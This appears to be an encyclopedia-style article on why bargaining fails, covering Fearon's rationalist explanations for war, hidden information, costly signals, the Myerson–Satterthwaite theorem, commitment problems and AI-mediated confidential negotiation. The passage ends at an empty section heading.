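# Why parties with different preferences fail to agree: irrational and structural obstacles to bargaining

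## What bargaining failure is, and how to tell its causes apart

Bargaining is an attempt by two or more parties with different preferences to agree on terms they will all accept. House sales, wage rounds, lawsuits and peace conferences all involve it. Often the result is a bargaining failure, an outcome that is worse for all the parties than some deal that was open to them. For example, workers strike for a month and then sign roughly what they could have signed at the start, or two states fight a war and end it with a border they might have drawn beforehand. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have all tried to explain such failures. The idea now dominates the study of armed conflict, where Lake and Wan (2025) call the view of war as a bargaining failure the modern paradigm.

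Explanations for bargaining failure fall into two broad groups, irrational and structural obstacles. An irrational obstacle is a cause of failure that would disappear if the parties reasoned correctly from what they know and want. Anger, overconfidence, and careless guesses about what the other side wants can all be irrational obstacles. A structural obstacle is a feature of the situation that makes even parties who reason correctly miss a deal. Good advice or calming down may remove an irrational obstacle, but removing a structural one requires changing the situation, for instance by giving each side a way to check what the other is doing.

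### Different preferences do not block agreement

Differences in what people want often make a deal worth having, so they don't by themselves explain a failure to agree. Suppose A and B have two issues to settle. Getting its way completely is worth 80 to A on the first issue and 20 on the second. For B, the values are reversed. Half of an issue is worth half as much. If they split each issue evenly, each party gets 40 + 10 = 50. If A gets its way on the first issue and B on the second, each gets 80.

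The trade works because A and B disagree about which issue matters more. If both had valued the issues at 80 and 20, every division would have given them a combined 100, and any gain for A would have been an equal loss for B.

Psychologists call this kind of trade logrolling. *Negotiating Deals* (De Dreu, 2014), a review of the psychological research, gives the example of a landowner selling to the owner of a hotel chain. The landowner cares most about long-term risk, and the hotel owner wants a quick deal more than a low price. A deal that protects the landowner from risk and transfers the land quickly can suit both better than meeting halfway on every point. Adding issues to the agenda helps because two parties are unlikely to rank a long list in exactly the same order.

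People still miss these trades. De Dreu reports that negotiators who lack information about the other side's priorities tend to assume that the other side wants the same things just as much as they do, so that one party's gain must be the other's loss. They also underestimate how much the other side gives up when it makes a concession, and feel no need to return it. Two parties who reason this way may well settle for a deal worth 50 to each and be satisfied with it. This is still a bargaining failure, because they could have agreed on a deal worth 80 to each.

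### When a deal exists

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than go without one, and it depends on what the party expects if the talks collapse. A seller who already holds an offer of $300,000 for a house will take no less from anyone else. If a buyer would pay up to $320,000, every price between the two figures leaves both better off than no sale. Those prices make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to its result without a deal. (Handbooks such as Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* use the terms "reservation price" and "zone of possible agreement".) If the buyer would pay at most $280,000, there is no bargaining range, so the two are deadlocked and are right to walk away.

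A deadlock and a bargaining failure look much the same from outside, because in both cases the parties talked and nobody signed. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate without a world government, recommends checking for deadlock before looking for less common explanations. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, there would have been no missed agreement to explain.

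That is sound advice for a house sale. It is less clearly right where the alternative to a deal is a fight, because fighting destroys things that the parties could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the point with a small example. Two parties are bargaining over $100, and they may keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The expected result of fighting, for each side, is

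0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30.

So neither side should accept less than $30, and neither has reason to fight if offered more. Any whole-dollar split of the $100 that gives each side at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

The general version needs only a few symbols. Let x be A's share of whatever is in dispute, running from 0 (B gets everything) to 1 (A gets everything), so that B's share is 1 − x. Let p be the probability that A would win a fight, and let cA and cB be what the fight would cost A and B, measured on the same scale, so that a cost of 0.2 equals a fifth of the whole prize. A expects p − cA from fighting and prefers any x above that. B expects 1 − p − cB, which means B prefers peace as long as x stays below p + cB. The bargaining range therefore runs from

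p − cA to p + cB.

With p at 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, the bargaining range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the dollar example. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight. The balance of strength, p, determines only where the range lies. If A is stronger, it gets better terms, but the range does not close. Because the costs are measured relative to the prize, two states with little to win from each other have a wide range even if a war between them would do modest damage.

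### What the result assumes

Fearon needs three assumptions to get this far, and each of them can fail.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that the parties know there is one. If both sides feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from the fight, and their demands add up to $160. If each puts its chances at 70 percent, each expects $50, so their demands add up to exactly $100, and any further optimism leaves no split that both would accept. Such optimism can come from patriotic wishful thinking or from honest analysts who cannot cope with the complexity of a war. Fearon counts neither as fully rational. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. That leaves private information (facts that one side has and the other cannot observe) as the only fully rational source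 of the disagreement. The disagreement leads to a bargaining failure rather than a deadlock, because the range from $30 to $70 still exists at the true odds, even though the parties cannot see it.

The second assumption is that neither side likes risk. Each either prefers half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, or is indifferent between them. If both dislike risk, the range of deals they prefer to fighting is wider than the formula gives, and it exists even if fighting costs nothing. If both like risk, there may be no such range. Suppose each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole, and a fight costs a fifth of the value of total victory. Fighting at even odds is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, so each would need about 55 percent of the prize to settle, which they cannot both have. They would still do better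 to toss a coin for the full $100 and save the cost of the fight, provided the loser could be trusted to pay up. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such tastes, and mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

Finally, the stakes must be divisible. If a prize can only go whole to one side, there may be no settlement inside the bargaining range. But a side payment, a concession on another issue or a lottery would in principle create one, so we usually still have to explain why the parties used none of these.

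### Why costly fights happen anyway

The puzzle is why two sides sometimes fight when both know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Fearon sorts the explanations into three kinds.

One is that leaders are irrational, at least some of the time. They neglect the costs or misjudge where their actions will lead.

Another answer is that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. If A's leader bears none of the $20 cost, A's reservation value rises from $30 to $50, but splits that give A between $50 and $70 are still possible. A deal becomes impossible only if the leader also gains enough from the fight itself. If war brings him popularity that he values at $30, he will want at least $80, and B will not concede more than $70. This is a deadlock between the leader and B, but it is a bargaining failure for A's citizens, who pay the $20, so the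 label depends on whom one counts as the party. Fearon thinks this mechanism is very important in practice but leaves it out of his article, which treats each state as a single actor.

Even rational leaders who weigh all the costs may fail to reach a deal. Fearon finds two convincing explanations. The parties may have private information and a reason to misstate it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal all prefer is out of reach because some party would later gain by breaking it. The survey *The bargaining theory of war and peace* counts close to a dozen rational sources of war in the literature. Williams, in *Data and Five Reasons for War*, summarises the economist Christopher Blattman's five reasons, rational and otherwise: leaders with unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions. Separating rational causes from others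 is also useful outside war. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, an article on settling disputes in general, separates strategic barriers and conflicts between principals and their agents from cognitive barriers and the devaluing of whatever the other side offers.

Real leaders are plainly not flawless reasoners, but *Causes of War*, a university lecture (Slantchev, 2005), argues for studying flawless reasoners because war between them is harder to explain than war that involves anger or blunders. If a cause would trap even perfect reasoners, goodwill or better understanding will not remove it. This is a good reason to study structural obstacles first, but it is not evidence that they caused any particular war.

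Two popular explanations of war do not explain why the parties fail to agree. The first is that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain from it. In an example from Slantchev, A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it $2 billion, and B has a 35 percent chance, at a cost of $1 billion. A's expected gain from fighting is therefore $4.5 billion and B's is $2.5 billion. These gains total $7 billion, so a peaceful division of the territory would leave another $3 billion to share. If they split that equally, A would get $6 billion and B $4 billion, which is more than either expects to gain from war.

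The other explanation, that no authority stood above the parties to stop them, is incomplete. Kenneth Waltz made this argument famous in *Man, the State, and War*, writing that wars occur because nothing prevents them. But states are also free to settle, which would spare them the losses of war. The absence of a world government is also constant, while conflict is not. Oye observes that states have had both arms races and arms control, and both trade wars and tariff truces, under the same lack of authority. Fearon accepts that the missing authority matters, but he asks for an explanation that people leave out, of how its absence prevents states from reaching a particular bargain.

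### Two games that leave out the haggling

The prisoner's dilemma is often used to discuss failed cooperation. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, a prisoner gets a lighter punishment by confessing. So both confess, and both fare worse than if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a friendlier version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must choose whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, so the swap that both want does not happen.

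In the stag hunt, a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If they all hold their places, they all eat well. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit gets a light meal and lets the stag escape. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, so the only danger is that one will doubt the others and leave. Skyrms (2003), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each does best to row if the other rows.

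Neither game involves haggling, because Bill and Rose have only one possible trade and the hunters all want the same stag. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which several workable deals are better for everyone than no deal, but the parties rank them differently. The $100 example has dozens of such deals. The prisoner's dilemma models what comes afterwards, when the parties have agreed on terms and each is tempted to cheat.

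Most real cooperation involves both stages, and problems in the later one can cause problems in the earlier one. Fearon points out that parties who expect any agreement to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Talks may then appear to be stuck on the wording of a clause when the real problem is that neither side believes the other would honour it.

### A test for failed negotiations

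Most cases can be classified with two questions. The first is whether a deal existed that every party would have preferred to what happened. If not, the case is a deadlock, and there is no failure to explain. If such a deal did exist, the second question is whether parties who reasoned perfectly would have found it and kept it. If they would have, the obstacle was irrational. Otherwise, it was structural: private information, a commitment problem, or incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that the parties made before knowing each other's and that cannot all be met.

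Perfect reasoning here means reasoning perfectly from what the parties knew at the time. A buyer who bids slightly too low on good evidence and loses the house has made no mistake. The test also takes preferences as given, so a party that would accept a loss to see its rival suffer counts as rational, though its spite may shrink or eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept.

The outcome of the talks is not enough to apply the test. In the earlier example, A and B each value one issue at 80 and the other at 20, and they settle at 50 each. If each assumed that the other shared its priorities and never thought to ask, the obstacle was irrational, and one frank conversation would have gained each of them 30. But perhaps A hid that it cared little about the second issue, hoping to get something in return for giving way, and B did the same on the first. Then the secrecy may have been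 sensible on both sides, and advice to reason more carefully would not have got them to 80.

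## Models of hidden information

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and that each would win a fight half the time. Fighting would cost A 20 and B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which. A tough B, whose cost is 10, expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight and will accept any share of at least 40. A weak B, whose cost is 40, expects 50 − 40 = 10 and will accept any share of at least 10. A makes a single demand, and B either agrees or fights.

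### Demanding more and risking refusal

A can safely demand 60, because even tough B would accept the remaining 40. But A could also demand 90. Weak B would accept the remaining 10, while tough B would fight, and A would expect 50 − 20 = 30 from the fight. If q is the probability that B is weak, demanding 90 gives A an average of

90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q,

which exceeds 60 when q is more than one half. With q at 0.6, the demand for 90 brings A 66 on average, and a 40 percent chance of a fight. Nothing between 60 and 90 is worth demanding, since tough B refuses anything above 60 and weak B accepts anything up to 90.

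Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Even if A demands 90 and B fights, the demand was A's better choice given what it knew. The fight is still a bargaining failure, because it destroys 30, and any split that gave tough B between 40 and 70 would have left both sides better off. A higher cost of fighting makes A more careful. If fighting cost A 50 instead of 20, demanding 90 would be its better choice only when q exceeded two thirds.

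Fearon uses a model of this kind to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the example, both sides agree that the odds are even, and war can still break out because A is unsure of one thing only, how much a fight would hurt B.

Whether the parties fight also depends on who sets the terms. If a rule imposed an even split, nobody would fight, because A and both kinds of B each expect at most 40 from fighting. But A has no reason to welcome the rule if it can make the demand itself and expects 66 from doing so.

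### Why asking does not help

A would learn nothing by asking B whether it is tough. A weak B would say yes, just as a tough B would, because being believed would raise its share from 10 to 40. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that they bind no one and do not directly affect either side's payoff. Fearon proves more generally that, in his model, if an announcement does not directly affect payoffs and A does not pick its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will stay the same.

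Fearon notes that cheap talk can sometimes show a willingness to negotiate seriously, and that parties who meet often in similar circumstances may build reputations that make their words believable.

A government may also be tempted to hide its strength because revealing it would help the enemy prepare, or to hide its willingness to fight because it does not want to look like the aggressor. Fearon finds that governments misrepresented both their strength and their resolve before the wars of 1904 and 1914.

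### Signals that cost something

B's claim to be tough would be more credible if B backed it with a costly signal, an act that shows strength or resolve because a weaker party would gain nothing overall by copying it. Weak B would gain 30 by passing for tough, so the act itself would have to impose a loss of at least 30 on weak B. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public threats that would embarrass the government if it backed down.

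Tough B must also want to send the signal. In the example it does not, because A's demand leaves B with 40 whether or not A believes B is tough. A tough party will accept losses to prove its toughness only if it expects to keep some of what peace saves.

Costly signals can make war more likely. A fight costs weak B 40 and tough B only 10, so tough B is more willing to take actions that might start one. A troop mobilisation is therefore evidence that B is tough, and a rational government may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight.

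In earlier models, public threats could reveal resolve, but only one side could have the disputed prize. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, let the sides divide it. In their model, a leader promises the public a minimum share and is punished at home for accepting less. A modest promise does not reveal toughness, because a weak leader would copy it to get a better offer. A tough leader therefore has to promise more than the other side would ever concede. In the example, A expects 30 from fighting and so will never give up more than 70. Tough B would have to raise its own minimum above 70. A would then know that B was tough, but they would still fight because no division would satisfy both.

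Public promises can still prevent a war even when A learns nothing about B from them, because they can make it less attractive for A to gamble on a high demand. Suppose both kinds of B make a moderate promise, which raises weak B's minimum from 10 to 25 and leaves tough B's at 40. The most A can now get from weak B is 75 instead of 90, and gambling on that demand is worthwhile only if q exceeds two thirds. At q = 0.6, A will choose the safe demand of 60, and nobody fights. Tarar and Leventoğlu leave open whether other costly signals, such as mobilisation, would also lose their value once the prize can be divided.

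### Sales that no procedure can rescue

In the dispute over 100, A knows that a mutually beneficial deal exists with either kind of B, but buyers and sellers often don't know whether one exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in such cases no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade.

Their theorem concerns a seller with a single indivisible object and one potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself and regards the other's value as an independent random draw from some range. Any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties care only about their average profit, regardless of risk. Either may stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, every procedure will sometimes leave the object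 with the seller even though the buyer values it more.

The proof starts by showing that it is enough to study procedures in which both parties report their values honestly. Whatever the bargaining rules, the parties could instead report their values to a broker, who works out how each would have bargained and imposes the result. If each party's bargaining strategy was already its best, neither can gain by lying to the broker, because it could have made the same gain by bargaining differently.

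Traders, however, will report their values honestly only if lying would not earn them more. A buyer who values the object at 80 could pretend to value it at 70 in the hope of paying less, so the procedure must leave it at least as much profit as the pretence would. A buyer's expected profit therefore has to rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the object. Likewise, a seller's expected profit has to rise as its value falls, at a rate equal to its chance of selling. The question is whether the gains from trade are large enough to cover both profits.

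Take the case where each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v. Its expected profit must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers need an average of 1/6 as well, so the two together need 1/3. But all the worthwhile trades create an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. In general the shortfall is

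∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values lie below t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. It is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

Since nobody covers the shortfall, some worthwhile trades have to fail. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of cases, or about 28 percent, although trade would be worthwhile in half of them. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture 27/32, or 84 percent, of the possible gains. (Economists have looked for losses of this kind in used-car and eBay sales.)

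A simple game does as well as any procedure can in this case. Both parties name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. When values range from $0 to $100, in one equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of their own value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of their own value plus $8.33. A seller who values the item at $40 therefore asks for $51.67, while a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they miss a trade that would have given them a combined gain of $20. Neither has miscalculated, since each price is the best reply to the other's strategy.

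The theorem does not hold for every distribution of values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade takes place. But if the values in between have even a small probability, the impossibility result holds again.

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. They find that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. According to an earlier version of the paper, the losses also nearly vanish when there are very many buyers and sellers, and a third party who can cover the shortfall may help.

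Private information has different effects when the parties have more than one thing to trade. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties and two different assets. If the assets are worth more together than apart and each party owns one, efficient trade is sometimes possible, because a party that wants to complete the pair will pay well for the missing asset. If one party owns both, efficient trade is impossible. For assets that partly replace each other, efficient trade is possible only if one party starts with both. Even then, it depends on the unusual assumption that an owner may be better off with one asset than with two, as can happen with patents that carry maintenance fees. Adding issues to a negotiation can therefore help parties with private information, but it matters which issues they add and who controls them at the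 start.

### Where disagreement becomes irrational

So far the parties have hidden their own costs or values. They may also disagree about something neither controls, such as who would win a war. By Harsanyi's argument, rational parties can disagree about this only if they have private information. The game theorist Robert Aumann went further and argued that rational people cannot agree to disagree. If two people's estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, their estimates must be the same. Common knowledge means that both people know these things, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

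For example, suppose two countries have each secretly tested a new weapon, and both tests succeeded. Each country puts its own chance of winning a war at 70 percent. When each learns that the other is equally confident, it can infer that the other's test also went well, even if neither reveals its weapon. Both should then return to an estimate of 50 percent.

If two governments have heard each other's confident forecasts, accept them as sincere, and both still expect to win, at least one of them is not fully rational by this standard. It may be ignoring evidence, or it may be subject to what Fearon calls bounded rationality, the limits on how well people can reason.

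The argument also assumes that both sides held the same beliefs before they received their private information. People who start from different beliefs can each reason correctly from shared evidence and still disagree, and Aumann's result does not cover them. Anyone who accepts different starting beliefs as rational will count fewer disagreements as irrational obstacles.

Private information can explain why two sides disagree, but a full explanation of a war must also include what stops them from sharing it. Each side knows that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other side knows, and by pooling their information they could find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

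### Showing proof

A party that can prove what it says does not have to rely on cheap talk. Suppose that three people are selling cars worth $10,000, $8,000 and $6,000, and that each can prove a car's quality at no cost. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay the average, $8,000, so the owner of the best car shows proof. Buyers will then pay only $7,000 for either of the other two, so the owner of the $8,000 car shows proof as well. Buyers can now infer that the remaining car is the worst. Economists call this process unraveling. When it works, the ability to prove facts is enough to bring out hidden information, even if nobody has a duty to disclose it.

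Unraveling can fail if proof is expensive, if buyers are unsure whether a silent seller has any proof to show, or if the proof would expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example of the last case, adapted from a model of war by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not attack on a guess. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

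A party may also fear that the other side will use what it reveals to offer only the least it will take. An employer who learned the lowest wage a worker would accept could offer exactly that. *From Design to Disclosure* finds that, in such situations, being able to prove its information can leave a party worse off. The other side may treat silence as an admission when proof is available, whereas silence reveals nothing when nobody can prove anything.

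DiGiovanni and Clifton explore a remedy in which disclosure depends on what the other side has committed to do. In their model, each party delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other party's device. Country 2 could submit a program that reveals its strength and its weak point only if country 1's program will accept an agreed split and refrain from attacking. Otherwise, the program reveals nothing and punishes country 1.

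They prove that with such devices any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each party, given its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient deals that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out. In that theorem, the parties have to receive enough profit to keep them from lying. That profit isn't needed here, because the other side can verify the facts.

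Programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates if the other would. The small probability ensures that the chain of simulations ends, but it also lets a program that cheats gain a little. If this probability is 1 percent, the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

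The theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible. Many poor outcomes are also equilibria, so the parties would still have to settle on a good one. They would also have to prove that the program they show is the one that governs their behaviour, without exposing the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this.

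### Agents that inspect and forget

People cannot unlearn what they have seen, so it is risky to show them a secret before they have agreed to anything. Software may be able to forget. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an inventor who needs an investor. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. The investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, and need not pay after seeing it. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and gets 40.

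In their proposal, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The inventor's agent reveals the idea and the agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. If the agents split the extra 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

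The protection is limited because real hardware has flaws and its makers could collude to steal a secret. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that a secret is safe only up to a certain value, which depends on how many providers would have to collude, the risk of detection and the penalty. A state's most important military secrets may well be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay. Partial disclosure can still help when a secret's value is above the safe level.

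Schlegel and Sun (2025) extend the idea to war in *Conditional Recall*. In their scenario, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither side can use the visit to plan an attack. Human generals can't forget on demand, but AI inspectors might, provided that each country could be sure no copy of the information had left the building.

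Forgetting can also make bargaining less efficient. In another of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer's value for the product could be anything from $0 to $100. A shop that remembers its customers charges $30 on the first day. Customers with values between $30 and $60 don't buy that day, because if they did, the shop would charge them $60 on the second. A shop that forgets its customers charges $50 on both days. Over the two days, it earns an average of $50 per customer instead of $45. But if the product costs the shop nothing, the average combined gains of shop and customer fall from $77.50 to $75.

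AI agents may not make good use of a secure environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 test runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an insecure environment and 0.45 when it claimed the environment was secure. Adding a certificate that confirmed the claim raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed certificate cut it to 0.09. The valid certificate's effect varied by model, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53.

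In a secure environment, a rational agent acting for an inventor would reveal everything, so by that standard most of the models held back too much. But Bottazzi and Park only simulated the secure environment and its certificates, and a model that distrusted these protections was not necessarily reasoning badly. In a separate test with the board game Diplomacy, they expected confidential negotiation to help language models form alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

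### Why a fight would last

Hidden information can explain why a fight starts, but the political scientist Robert Powell objected that it explains much less well why a fight goes on for years. In the opening example, A could make only one demand. Suppose instead that A can make a new demand every day, and that a day's fighting does little damage. If B refuses to give up 90, A can ask for 60 the next day. Weak B expects this, and will fight for a day to keep another 30. A therefore learns little from a refusal and has little to gain by starting high. The faster A can make new offers, the sooner it comes down to 60, and the less fighting there is. Years of battle should also reveal much of what each side was hiding at the start. Powell thought that commitment problems often explained long wars better.

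His objection has less force when offers are slow, for instance because a government needs months to get each one past its allies and its parliament, or when each side suspects that the other may never give way. Schlegel and Sun illustrate the second case with a model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. A buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the seller values at $2,000. The buyer has offered $4,000 and the seller has asked for $10,000. Each thinks the other might be too stubborn ever to move, and each pretends to be that stubborn in the hope that the other will give in. Either could end the wait by accepting the other's price, for a profit of $2,000, and in equilibrium neither expects to do better by waiting. The sale could have created $10,000 of profit, but because of the delay the two expect only $4,000 between them. Faster offers would not help, because each can already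 accept at any moment.

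## Models of agreements that cannot be enforced

Some wars begin after the uncertainty about an opponent's aims has cleared. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939. For years the British government did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. By late August it had a much better idea, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him. The usual models of hidden information cannot produce this result, because in them a side that knows exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers conceding that much to fighting. Powell therefore recommends asking why parties might fight even when they know everything about each other's strength, costs and aims.

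When no court or police force can uphold a deal, the obstacle to agreement is a commitment problem. Only a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side gains by keeping, will last.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon begins with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither has reason to believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

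States are in the same position if attacking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. Whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side suffers losses worth 0.15 in a war. A expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only for a share at least that large. The same is true of B, and no division can satisfy both because their shares would have to total at least 1.10.

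In general, let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and ps its chance if B does. A will keep to a division x only if x is above pf − cA, and B only if x is below ps + cB. No division meets both conditions when

pf − ps > cA + cB,

that is, when the gain from attacking first exceeds the combined costs of war. Here the gain is 0.4 and the costs are 0.3. There are still deals that both sides prefer to war. If they attack at the same moment, with even odds, each expects only 0.35, so an even split would suit both better. But the split isn't self-enforcing. If B waits, A gets 0.55 by attacking and 0.5 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 0.35 by attacking too and 0.15 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

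With higher costs, the game becomes a stag hunt. If war costs each side 0.25, attacking first yields only 0.45, so neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this problem by talking. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that each side's fear of a surprise attack could feed the other's until one attacked. Powell has argued that this would not happen between rational adversaries.

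### Why repeated dealings do not help

People who trade with each other every month can often keep their agreements without a court to enforce them. Suppose cheating would gain a trader $20 today but cost them $10 a month in lost business from then on. The trader will stay honest unless they care very little about the future. Fearon models the enforcement of international agreements the same way, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

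This kind of enforcement depends on the victim being able to retaliate. A gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot do so, and neither can a state that has lost everything in a surprise attack. A longer future doesn't make peace more attractive in such cases. If the prize in the example pays out every year, peace gives A half of all future payments, while attacking first gives it a 70 percent chance of getting them all. Adding more years raises the value of both in the same proportion. If A suffers the losses from the war only once, a longer future makes attacking more tempting.

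Fearon finds that military technology favouring attackers creates this problem only where attacking raises a side's chance of winning. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range of stable deals narrows but does not disappear. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes more frightening, and the range may widen.

He also doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to rule out every stable deal. The European leaders of July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more likely shrink the range of stable deals, which makes other obstacles, such as private information, more harmful.

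### Growing stronger after the deal

Now suppose that attacking first brings no advantage, but A is growing stronger. In Fearon's model, the prize yields an income of 1 every year, forever. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. There can be only one war, and the winner gets the whole prize from then on. Both sides value next year's income at δ times this year's, where δ lies between 0 and 1. All the income from now on is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

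A would win a war this year with probability p1. From next year on, its chance rises to p2 and stays there. Fighting costs B cB. To find out whether B will fight now, start with the later years. A war next year would be worth

(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB

to B. A will then demand as much as it can without provoking a war, so B will get exactly this amount from peace. (This assumes that fighting would still be worth something to B.) This year, the most A can do for B is let it have the entire prize, which is worth 1. If B keeps the peace, it can therefore expect at most

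1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].

If B fights now, while it is still relatively strong, it expects

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.

B fights if the last amount is larger than the one before it. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition for war:

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Let δ be 0.9 and p1 be 0.4, and let each side lose 2 if there is a war. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, fighting next year will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. B can then get at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 from peace, so it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.45, fighting next year will be worth 3.5, and B can get up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 from peace, so A can offer B enough to prevent an attack. B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 0.467.

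A permanent even split would have prevented the war in the first case, because it would be worth 5 to each side, whereas B expects 4 from the war and A expects 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. But once A's chance of winning reached 0.7, A could demand 90 percent of the prize every year, and B would give in. B knows this, so it would not believe A's promise to keep the split even.

B goes to war to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A grew stronger, not because it fears an attack. In the model, A never attacks B after growing stronger, because B gives way. Fearon applies this to the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it great leverage over American policy.

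The war can happen even if A is not especially greedy and B does not misjudge it. Both know the odds and would like to avoid the losses of war, and B distrusts A only because of what A will be able to demand. B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, A would gain less from growing stronger, and B would not need to attack now.

Fearon considers preventive motives more common than the fear of a first strike. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon suspects that preventive motives seldom cause war alone and usually make it more likely in combination with something else, such as private information.

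### Concessions that weaken the side that makes them

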